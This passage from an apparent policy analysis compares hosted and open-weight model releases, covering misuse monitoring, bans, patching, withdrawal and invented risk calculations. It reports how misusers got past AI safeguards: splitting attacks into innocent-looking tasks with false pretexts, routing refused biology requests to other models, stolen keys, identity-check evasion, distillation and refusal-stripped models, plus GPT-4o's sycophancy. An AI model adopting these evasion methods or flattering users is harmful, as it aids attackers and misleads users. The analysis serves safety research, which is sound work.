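Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help before an attack, and 67 per cent had asked for help developing malware. Only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had broken into, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this gap may arise because the score counts how much the model contributed. A user's technical skill and the number of techniques they used only weakly predicted the rest of the score. Anthropic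 has since extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques that high-scoring users favoured. It needed the logs to identify those techniques.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The highest-scoring user in that study was a group that Anthropic believes had Chinese state sponsorship. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes software the group built around the coding agent Claude Code. The software had Claude break each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and hand them to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

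Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. This sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

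Anthropic does not say how many accounts it closed or when the campaign began, so we do not know how long the group had used Claude before the first ban. That figure would best show how well the monitoring worked. The group had time to break into several networks and copy data. In typical sequences that Anthropic describes, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and two to six hours to extract a database and sort its contents. An investigation that takes days can stop the same accounts from starting more attacks, but it cannot prevent those that finish within hours.

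A ban also leaves the attacker with whatever they have already gained. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some networks, and those teams might no longer have needed Claude. Warning the victims may have been as useful as closing the accounts, because a victim who knows about an intrusion can remove the intruder.

### A blocked grant application

A case from May 2026 shows what monitoring can add even when a classifier works. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study changes that help it spread and evade immunity. Such work can support vaccine development but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but a military institute was to carry out the work.

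The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, and a system that only blocked requests would have done nothing more. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and the platform hid this by sending their traffic through the United States. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

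Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform further through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent forbidden biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results.

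The investigation gave Anthropic and the authorities information they would not otherwise have had, but the bans caused only a short interruption. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, so it would be wrong to count this as a foiled biological attack.

### How much happens before a ban

Other cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 vary widely in how much people had done before the company acted.

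| Case | How long it ran | Accounts involved | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Several weeks | A hidden identity, using an anonymous email address | Thousands of messages, with limited help from older, weaker models |
| Reseller whose customers included a poxvirus researcher | Days | One account shared by more than a dozen customers | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour |
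| Activist attacking European political groups | About a month | Stolen access keys belonging to other customers | Access to at least 14 organisations and theft of 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |
| Alibaba copying Claude's abilities | May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups | More than 151 million exchanges |

In the bird flu case, classifiers limited the damage by confining the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. In the poxvirus case, the application was about weakening a virus, and the classifier let it through. The customer already had the document when Anthropic closed the account.

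### Coming back under another name

The Alibaba case concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to copy Claude this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. The total it later attributed to Alibaba alone was more than nine times as large. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, but it has little reason to exaggerate how often people evade its bans.

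At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That many requests from one account may look normal for a customer running a coding agent, so investigators have to find what the accounts have in common.

Distillation can also copy some of the capabilities of a model behind a monitored API, but it does not copy the safeguards. If the company that made the copy publishes its weights, people can use those capabilities without being monitored. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if few of the exchanges it was trained on concern those subjects. Anthropic also reports that Z.AI tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another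 American company's model. If so, distillation may account for some of GLM-5.3's improvement at hacking.

Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But it has to notice something suspicious first. Identity checks also do little about stolen access keys, since the real customer may have passed every check. The activist in the table rotated between stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals used bots to get through identity verification at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. They also lured people to imitation verification sites, where the victims completed a genuine check and the criminals took over the verified session. Similar methods might also work against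 an AI developer's checks.

### What the logs leave out

Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. Businesses with confidential data have good reasons to want them. But the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content, and after the bans its customers kept reaching Claude through partners with these agreements. Classifiers can still check a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot later connect it to others. Anthropic has concluded that safe access to advanced biology will require at least some data retention and evidence of who the user is and where they work.

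Retained logs may still not show what a user is trying to do. One researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned that researcher, and another who worked on venoms, for using Claude from unsupported regions. The biology classifier had let most of their work through, as Anthropic intended, because the research could lead to medicines. The company might have had no clear grounds for banning a scientist who did the same work in a supported country.

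Nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected. The cyber study covered only the 832 accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in enough detail. The share with a score of medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Such a search can show that concerning work exists on a platform, but not what share of it the developer has found.

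Each developer also sees only the part of a project that uses its models. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also ran another model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see it. Companies could learn more by sharing information, but Rao and colleagues list poor information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring. They also list the difficulty of keeping logs when a system runs across many organisations' computers, which is worse for open weights.

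### Who can watch an open-weight model

Some monitoring is still possible after an open release because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. The host runs the model on its own servers, so it can record requests and close accounts much as the original developer could. For example, Anthropic says that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic could see this only because it was in effect hosting the service, and Moonshot could have seen it too.

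However, a host monitors use only if it chooses to, and a user it bans can take the same model to another host. Someone with enough hardware can run the model without a host. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so less capable misusers may have to rely on a host. The professional teams most able to restore missing knowledge are also the most able to run the modified model privately.

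Model repositories, the sites where people publish and download weights, can see who uploads a model and can remove one that breaks their rules, but they cannot see what anyone asks it after downloading it. Casper and colleagues report that even Hugging Face can struggle to find models that violate its policies, because there are so many and new ones arrive constantly. A copy with its virology knowledge restored would be especially hard to spot if its description did not mention virology. The repository would have to test what the model knows, and testing whether someone could easily restore missing knowledge would require training the model further.

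Fingerprints could help trace such copies. A developer can build a hidden signal into the weights, or researchers can compare two sets of weights to judge whether one descends from the other. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on models that combine several parents. Common changes, such as fine-tuning or compressing a model, can erase watermarks that mark its output. In 2025, Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models and found no mention of any way to trace copies, though some developers may use one without saying so.

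Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model, not the person using it. If investigators recovered the weights after an attack, they could learn which release the attacker started from, but they would need other evidence to find the attacker.

Reports of misuse on comparable APIs, such as the study of 832 banned accounts, are also useful to an open-weight developer, since people who misuse an open model for hacking probably want many of the same things. But the two groups differ. The chikungunya platform sent requests to other models because Claude would refuse them, so an open-weight developer may most need to know about the requests that API developers never receive.

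### Knowledge removal leaves no record

If the person who wrote the chikungunya application had instead used an open-weight model with virology filtered out, the model might have given poor help, and the person might have moved on to another one. No one would have discovered the platform, its links to military institutions or its other customers. A better filter would not change this, because filtering collects no information about who is using the model.

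For the same reason, the developer would struggle to learn where its filter had failed. If a hosted model gives useful answers on a hazardous subject that the developer overlooked, the developer may see users asking about it in the logs. With downloaded weights, the developer has to hope an outside researcher notices and reports the problem before someone exploits it.

Knowledge removal works equally well against people whom monitoring misses, such as those using a new account, a stolen key or a service that keeps no customer data, at least until someone restores the knowledge or supplies it in the prompt. It also requires no record of what innocent users ask. This benefits hospitals and companies with confidential data, but it gives the same privacy to someone planning an attack.

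## Patching and withdrawing a model after release

Monitoring is most useful if the developer can act on the results. A ban stops one user, but monitoring can also reveal problems with the model itself, such as a way around its safeguards or a dangerous ability that tests missed. A developer that hosts the model can then patch it or its safeguards, or withdraw access, for every user at once.

### Two cases from hosted models

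On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and users did not have to install anything for either fix.

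The fault was not a misuse risk, so we can't infer from it how quickly OpenAI would notice someone planning an attack. The fault had also spread because OpenAI could change everyone's model at once. A downloaded model at least doesn't change after its user tests it.

The main case from 2026 concerned misuse. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

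The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

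In these two cases, a prompt change took hours, a rollback about a day, and a new classifier more than two weeks. Being able to withdraw the model matters most when a fix is slow, because the host can keep people from exploiting the weakness while it works on a fix.

If Fable 5 had been an open release, the order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but people who already had one would have kept it. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. At that rate, people would have downloaded Fable 5 about 300,000 times in the three days before the order. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access once the weights are out.

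Before release, a developer can withhold an open-weight model just as it can withhold one it plans to host. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company could have done the same with an open-weight model.

### What an open developer can still do

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch. Many users probably will if the fault is one they dislike, such as constant flattery, but someone who wants to exploit a weakness has no reason to install the fix.

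Even users who are willing to update a model can be slow to do so. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) notes that safer versions of models come out rarely and cost a lot to deploy, so people keep using models with known safety gaps for long periods. It proposes adding a short prefix to the model's input that pushes its answers towards those of a safer model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a small file of weight changes that developers can extract once from a model and apply to many of its fine-tuned versions to strengthen safety behaviour that fine-tuning has weakened. Patches like these could save honest operators a lot of work, but anyone running the model can easily remove the adapter or leave out the prefix.

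Releasing a new version also does not change models that people have already built from the old one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that nobody has to evaluate these derivatives before using them, even if the original passed its safety tests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that 7 per cent were of models that had been modified at least twice.

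Changing the licence after release achieves little. Common licences such as Apache 2.0 grant permanent rights to the version they cover, so stricter terms would apply only to later versions. Terms that do apply are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

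The developer can also ask repositories to take files down. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive cyber work. A month later, the same maker still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals stripped out, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into systems, but removing a model's refusals does not prove that its maker intended this use. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

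Removing the original page may not matter much once other people have copied the model. 10a Labs found that one account, huihui-ai, had made 192 uncensored models, which other people had turned into roughly 1,800 repackaged copies.

Some people now preserve models deliberately. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a service that copies open models from Hugging Face into torrents, which let users download files from one another's computers. It lists official checksums so that users can confirm they have the genuine weights. The copies may not last forever, because few people share them. No model on the service's trending list had more than nine people sharing it, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which takes up 765 gigabytes, had only one. A takedown could therefore make a very large or unpopular model hard to find, but it is unlikely to do so for a model with millions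 of downloads.

### The value of deciding later

Özcan and colleagues warn that we may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. If so, the ability to withdraw it is valuable from the day of release, even if the developer never uses it. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

Suppose a model would bring 2 units of benefit a year for five years, with a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous and would also cause 10 units of harm a year. (Putting benefit and harm on one scale is itself open to dispute.) If the developer publishes the weights, the expected benefit over five years is 10 units and the expected harm is 5, for a net gain of 5. If the developer instead hosts it, discovers any danger after one year and withdraws the model, the expected net gain is 8.2 units. The difference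 of 3.2 units is the value of the option to withdraw. An open release would need to bring at least that much extra benefit to make up for losing the option.

More generally,

option value = *q* × *a* × *t* × (*sH* − *B*)

where *q* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *a* is the chance that the developer finds out and acts, and *t* is the number of years of use that the withdrawal prevents. *H* is the yearly harm from a dangerous model, *s* is the share of that harm that withdrawal would prevent, and *B* is the yearly benefit that users would lose. If *sH* is less than *B*, the developer should leave the model up, and the option is worth nothing.

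| Assumption changed | Option value |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| The developer acts after three years instead of one | 1.6 |
| The developer has only a 50 per cent chance of finding out and acting | 1.6 |
| Withdrawal prevents only 30 per cent of the harm | 0.4 |
| Equally dangerous models become public after 18 months, so that withdrawal helps for only half a year | 0.4 |

A good patch can be better than withdrawal because users keep most of the benefit. If a patch prevented 90 per cent of the harm and reduced the benefit to users by 10 per cent, the first figure in the table would rise from 3.2 to about 3.5.

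### How fixed weights become more useful

The option to patch or withdraw a model after release is useful because tests before release can't establish everything the model will ever be able to do. People keep finding ways to get more capability from the same weights.

Some of these are better methods of elicitation, which draw out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on a few examples, or letting it reason in several rounds, can raise its performance well above what its developer advertised. They call the unused ability a "capability overhang" and say it is poorly understood in open-weight models. Z.AI more than doubled its model's score on exploit development between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without any new pretraining. Someone else with the GLM-5.2 weights and enough computing power and skill might have made a similar gain.

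Developers can try to anticipate such gains. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, some of them about elicitation. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. But developers can only test with the methods and tools that exist at the time.

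New tools can greatly increase what a model can do after release. A model that its developer tested as a chatbot may later run inside software that lets it search for papers, write programs and retry when something fails. Other models can help too. For example, a new coding agent helped restore part of Evo 2's missing ability.

Cheaper computing lets a user make more attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, 100 attempts give about a 10 per cent chance of success, and 1,000 give about 63 per cent. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would let a budget for 100 attempts cover 1,000. More attempts help only if the user can recognise a success, so cheaper computing matters more for software exploits than for biology.

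Hosted models become more useful in the same ways, but a host can retest an old model with new tools and then tighten its safeguards or retire it. A developer that has published a model's weights can also retest the model, but if the result is bad, it can do little except warn people.

### When withdrawal achieves less

Withdrawing a model prevents little harm if people who would misuse it can switch to an equally capable one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If those figures are right, a host that takes a year to discover a danger may have only a few months left, or none, before an equally capable open-weight model makes withdrawal much less useful.

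Anthropic used this argument against the order to suspend Fable 5. In its tests, every other model could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale, but others could check the result because they had access to many of the same models. If the result is correct, the three-week suspension took the whole model away from paying customers but denied misusers almost nothing that the reported technique would have given them. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious such weaknesses are. Its four criteria are how far a weakness takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it.

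The argument is weaker for an ability that no public model has. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so withdrawing it could leave an attacker with a much less capable model. The estimates of how far open models lag also measure broad ability. An open model that matches a hosted one at coding or mathematics may still know much less virology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data.

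Hosts may also fail to patch or withdraw a model in time. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, its other results looked good, and it launched anyway. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only because the government ordered it to, and thought the order unnecessary. Withdrawing a popular model costs money and angers customers, so a company may wait for more evidence than the public would want. Even a prompt withdrawal does not stop people from using stolen weights. These are good reasons to value the host's power less than a simple account of hosting would suggest, but acting late still prevents some harm. In the example, a host that waits three years keeps half the option value.

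### Repairing a filter

Removing hazardous knowledge can make it less likely that a developer will need to patch a model, but it does not give the developer a way to patch the weights after release. In the example, if removal cut the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the option value would fall from 3.2 units to 0.64. A better filter therefore reduces what a developer gives up by publishing the weights. But the 2 per cent would have to include the chance that new tools, newly published data or cheaper retraining will undo the filter later, and those are the hardest risks to estimate at release.

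Suppose an outside researcher discovers that a filtered model has detailed knowledge of a group of viruses that the filter missed. A company that serves the model through an API could suspend access, train a classifier to block conversations about those viruses, and remove the knowledge from its next model. An open developer would have to filter the data again, train a new model and publish it, and people could still use and share the old one. If the developer explained why it was replacing the model, honest operators could more easily decide to switch, but misusers would also learn which version to keep.

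## A worked comparison of the two releases

A simple calculation can show how the safeguards combine and which ones most affect the comparison. All the inputs below are invented, and the calculation treats each step as independent of the others. The results therefore show how the comparison changes with its assumptions, not how many people would misuse a real model.

### A thousand would-be misusers

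Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model over a year. Call someone successful if they get the dangerous help they want from the model, whether or not an attack follows. The expected number of successful misusers is

*M* = Σ *N* × *b* × *s*

summed over groups of actors, where *N* is the number of people in the group, *b* is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, and *s* is the chance of finishing before a ban.

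A user of a full-knowledge API has to get past the classifiers and the model's refusals. If a project takes ten sessions, with a 0.2 chance of a ban in each, the chance of finishing without a ban, *s*, is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. A user of an open release with the knowledge removed has to restore that knowledge, but nobody can ban them, so *s* is 1.

| Group | People | API: chance of bypass | API: successful misusers | Open: chance of restoring | Open: successful misusers |
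|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Skilled people | 90 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Well-resourced actors | 10 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2.5 | | 13.4 |

In this comparison, the API does about five times better, even though everyone who restores the knowledge keeps it private. The 0.05 for skilled people may also be too low, given that an AI engineer with a coding agent partly restored Evo 2's missing ability in a weekend. If that figure were 0.5, the open-weight release's total would be about 54.

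Better removal of hazardous knowledge could reverse the result. If only the well-resourced actors could undo the removal, each with a 0.1 chance, the open release would have one successful misuser, fewer than the API. No published method is known to be that strong, and the computing needed to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs about $50.

### A restored copy and a leaked bypass

Now suppose someone publishes a restored copy and it reaches 30 per cent of the thousand. That gives 300 successful misusers, or 309 if we include those who don't get the copy but restore the knowledge themselves.

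An API can fail in a similar way. Suppose a way past its safeguards leaks to 30 per cent of users, and the host takes a month to fix it. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the leak accounts for 300 × 1/12 × 0.107, or about 2.7 successful misusers. Including those who get through without the leak, the API's total for the year is about 5.1.

Patching lowers the API's figure by a factor of 12 and bans lower it by a further factor of about 9, which is why it is 2.7 rather than 300. If the host took three months to patch the leak, the figure would be about 8. The calculation covers only one year. By the next year, the host has closed the leak, but new misusers can still download the restored copy.

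A restored copy can cancel the advantage of removal even if few people obtain it. If it were the only way to misuse the open release, the two releases would be equally safe when it reached about 0.25 per cent of would-be misusers, or two or three people in the thousand. With the strong removal described above, one person in the thousand already succeeds without the restored copy, so the threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent.

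That makes the strong-removal result fragile. If ten actors each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If a published copy would reach 30 per cent of misusers, the open release remains safer than the API only if each person who restores the knowledge has less than about a 1 in 200 chance of publishing it. Most misusers would probably keep their copies private, but a legitimate laboratory that shared its own restored version would have the same effect as a misuser who published one.

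A user with a copy of the model may still not get everything from it. 10a Labs cites a study by Sokhansanj in which models altered to remove their refusals complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. A similar rate here would reduce 300 to about 220, which hardly changes the comparison.

### How much depends on the bans

Without bans, the API would have 23 successful misusers, compared with 13.4 for private restoration. In this example, the API's classifiers and refusals are easier to get past than the filter is to undo, and the API is safer only because it can ban people. The API needs at least a 5 per cent chance of a ban per session to be safer than private restoration, and about a 27 per cent chance to be safer than the strong removal.

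Assuming that sessions are independent favours the API. Multiplying 0.8 by itself ten times treats someone who has escaped notice nine times as no less likely than anyone else to be caught the tenth time. More plausibly, some people are more careful than others. If half the misusers never attract attention and the other half have a 0.4 chance of a ban in each session, the average chance of a ban in the first session is still 0.2, but about half of all misusers now finish. The API's total rises from 2.5 to 11.6, almost as bad as private restoration.

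The same problem affects any estimate that multiplies safeguards' failure probabilities together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a set of safety techniques has a one in ten billion chance of failing together if their failures are independent. The API's safeguards may not fail independently, since one skill may help someone get past several of them. A person who can disguise a request well enough to pass a classifier can probably also make an account look ordinary.

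The API's safety also depends on how many sessions a misuser needs. If one session were enough, a 0.2 chance of a ban would leave the API with 18.4 successful misusers. Bans therefore protect best against long projects, such as biological work that takes months, and much less against someone who needs only one working exploit.

### Uplift and severity

Counting successful misusers treats a novice and a well-resourced group as equally dangerous. To estimate harm, we also need each group's uplift, *u*, here the increase in the chance of a successful attack, and the severity of that attack, *h*:

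expected harm = Σ *N* × *b* × *s* × *u* × *h*

Suppose full help from the model raises a novice's chance of causing an attack by 0.1 percentage points, and a skilled person's or well-resourced actor's by 1 point. Suppose also that an attack kills 100 people if a novice or skilled person carries it out, and 1,000 if a well-resourced actor does. Each novice who gets full help then adds 0.1 expected deaths, each skilled person adds 1, and each well-resourced actor adds 10.

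On these figures, the API leads to 6.4 expected deaths a year and the open release with strong removal leads to 10. The open release has fewer successful misusers, but its one misuser comes from the most dangerous group. It would lead to fewer expected deaths than the API only if a well-resourced misuser added less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a skilled one. That is possible, because a well-resourced actor may have other experts and tools and so gain less from the model.

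The calculation also leaves out anyone who uses the filtered model without restoring it. If the other 999 people each got 1 per cent of the full uplift by giving the model papers, that would add 2.7 expected deaths. If they each got two-thirds of the full uplift, as in the earlier example of an agent working from supplied papers, that would add 180. An API also gives some help to people whose most dangerous requests it refuses. A complete comparison would have to estimate this remaining uplift for both releases, because it could easily matter more than the restored copies.

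### Removal and monitoring together

The third option is an API model with the knowledge removed. A misuser has to get past the classifiers, avoid a ban and supply the knowledge the model lacks. Because they cannot retrain the weights privately, they have to paste the missing material into the conversation or, if the host allows it, upload it for fine-tuning. The host can check the material in both cases.

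This rough estimate assumes that the chance of making up for the missing knowledge is the same as the chance of restoring it in the open release (0.001, 0.05 and 0.8). Multiplying these by the API's bypass and ban figures gives about 0.5 successful misusers. If uploading virology papers also raised the chance of a ban from 0.2 to 0.3 per session, the total would fall to about 0.13.

| Release | Successful misusers | Expected deaths |
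|---|---|---|
| API, knowledge removed | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| API, full knowledge | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| API, full knowledge, with a one-month leak | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Open, removal that only well-resourced actors can undo | 1.0 | 10 |
| Open, knowledge restored privately | 13.4 | 85 |
| Open, restored copy reaching 30 per cent | 309 | 143 |

*The figures for open releases leave out help from the filtered model to people who have no restored version.*

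Hosting the filtered model instead of publishing it reduces the number of successful misusers about 28-fold. Removing the knowledge from the API model reduces the number of successful misusers about fivefold, but it cuts expected deaths by only a third, because the well-resourced actors, who account for most of the deaths, can usually find the missing material.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) distinguishes gating a capability, by monitoring or refusing requests, from shaping the model to lack it. The paper's calculation covers only gating. There seems to be no published test of how much misuse the two methods prevent when a developer applies both to the same model, so the 0.5 is a guess.

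### Counting time instead of successes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical API model that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They ask how much the safeguards delay people, rather than giving each person a fixed chance of getting past them.

The developer first pays a red team, people who attack the safeguards on its behalf, to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. This shows how long it takes to get each additional answer. Experts then estimate how long people would persist with an attack and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. The yearly risk is

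*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The uplift is the risk with the model deployed minus the risk without it.

Safeguards change *p*. If a user makes *Q* requests a day and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days, then

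*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

A user who has to evade safeguards makes the same progress, but later. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and the user can get ten a day. The project takes 10 days with an unguarded model, and 70 days if evading the safeguards takes another 60. With the safeguards, anyone who would give up after a month fails.

The same approach can describe an open release, although Clymer and colleagues do not use it that way. Restoring the knowledge takes time only once, while an API user may have to keep evading the safeguards. If the restoration took a weekend and worked fully, the project would take 12 days instead of the original 10. Someone who downloaded a restored copy would need little more than 10 days.

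This is also a better way to treat bans, because banned users often come back, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did within days. In the main test, the developer tells the red team when it would have lost an account and adds time to its score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

For leaks, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A developer that promised to respond within one month would therefore act in time. They warn that a month would be too slow if an attack took only a few days.

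They list six assumptions behind the uplift calculation, "some of which are false". The six include that attempts are independent and that they are spread evenly over the year. They think a developer can choose values cautious enough to allow for this. But their safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000. In the invented example, novices account for about 40 per cent of the API's successful misusers but less than 2 per cent of its expected deaths, so a developer could prove that novices pose little risk and still know little about the total risk.

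### Published estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies similar factors: the number of actors, attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage. It gives each input a range and runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. In this comparison, if the ban chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and the bypass chances could be half or twice the values above, the API's total could be anything from 0.3 to 16. That range includes both the strong-removal result of 1 and the private-restoration result of 13.4.

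Their approach also allows AI to change how many people try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack and estimated that AI increased the risk in seven, with no single factor explaining the increases. Assuming 1,000 misusers for each release may therefore miss part of the difference between the releases, for example if a free, unmonitored model attracts more misusers.

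The closest published comparison of release types, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), gives a much smaller gap between releases than the restored-copy example. It estimates the yearly damage from cyber attacks aided by a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview at $135.8 billion with open weights, $67.9 billion with a public API, $39.3 billion with a more strongly filtered API, and $0.32 billion with an API for vetted users. On these figures, knowledge removal would have to prevent 71 per cent of the open release's harm to match the filtered API and over 99.7 per cent to match the vetted one. For cyber skills, even 71 per cent looks unachievable without damaging the model's ordinary programming ability.

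But Anterola and colleagues assumed that open weights double the harm of a public API, and they describe that number as their own uncited guess. For the chance of completing one type of attack, they got 60 per cent from a test range but 8.4 per cent by multiplying the chances of each step. In biology, they found too little evidence to calculate a total.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did attempt one, for epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Righetti multiplies six factors for each of three groups of people: biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. If AI greatly improved their laboratory skill and attack planning, the estimated chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year. The 90 per cent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Righetti rates the evidence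 as strong for how many people have the education and money, and weak for how many could make a virus or would want to. At such low rates, the figure of a thousand would-be misusers a year is far too high for this type of attack.

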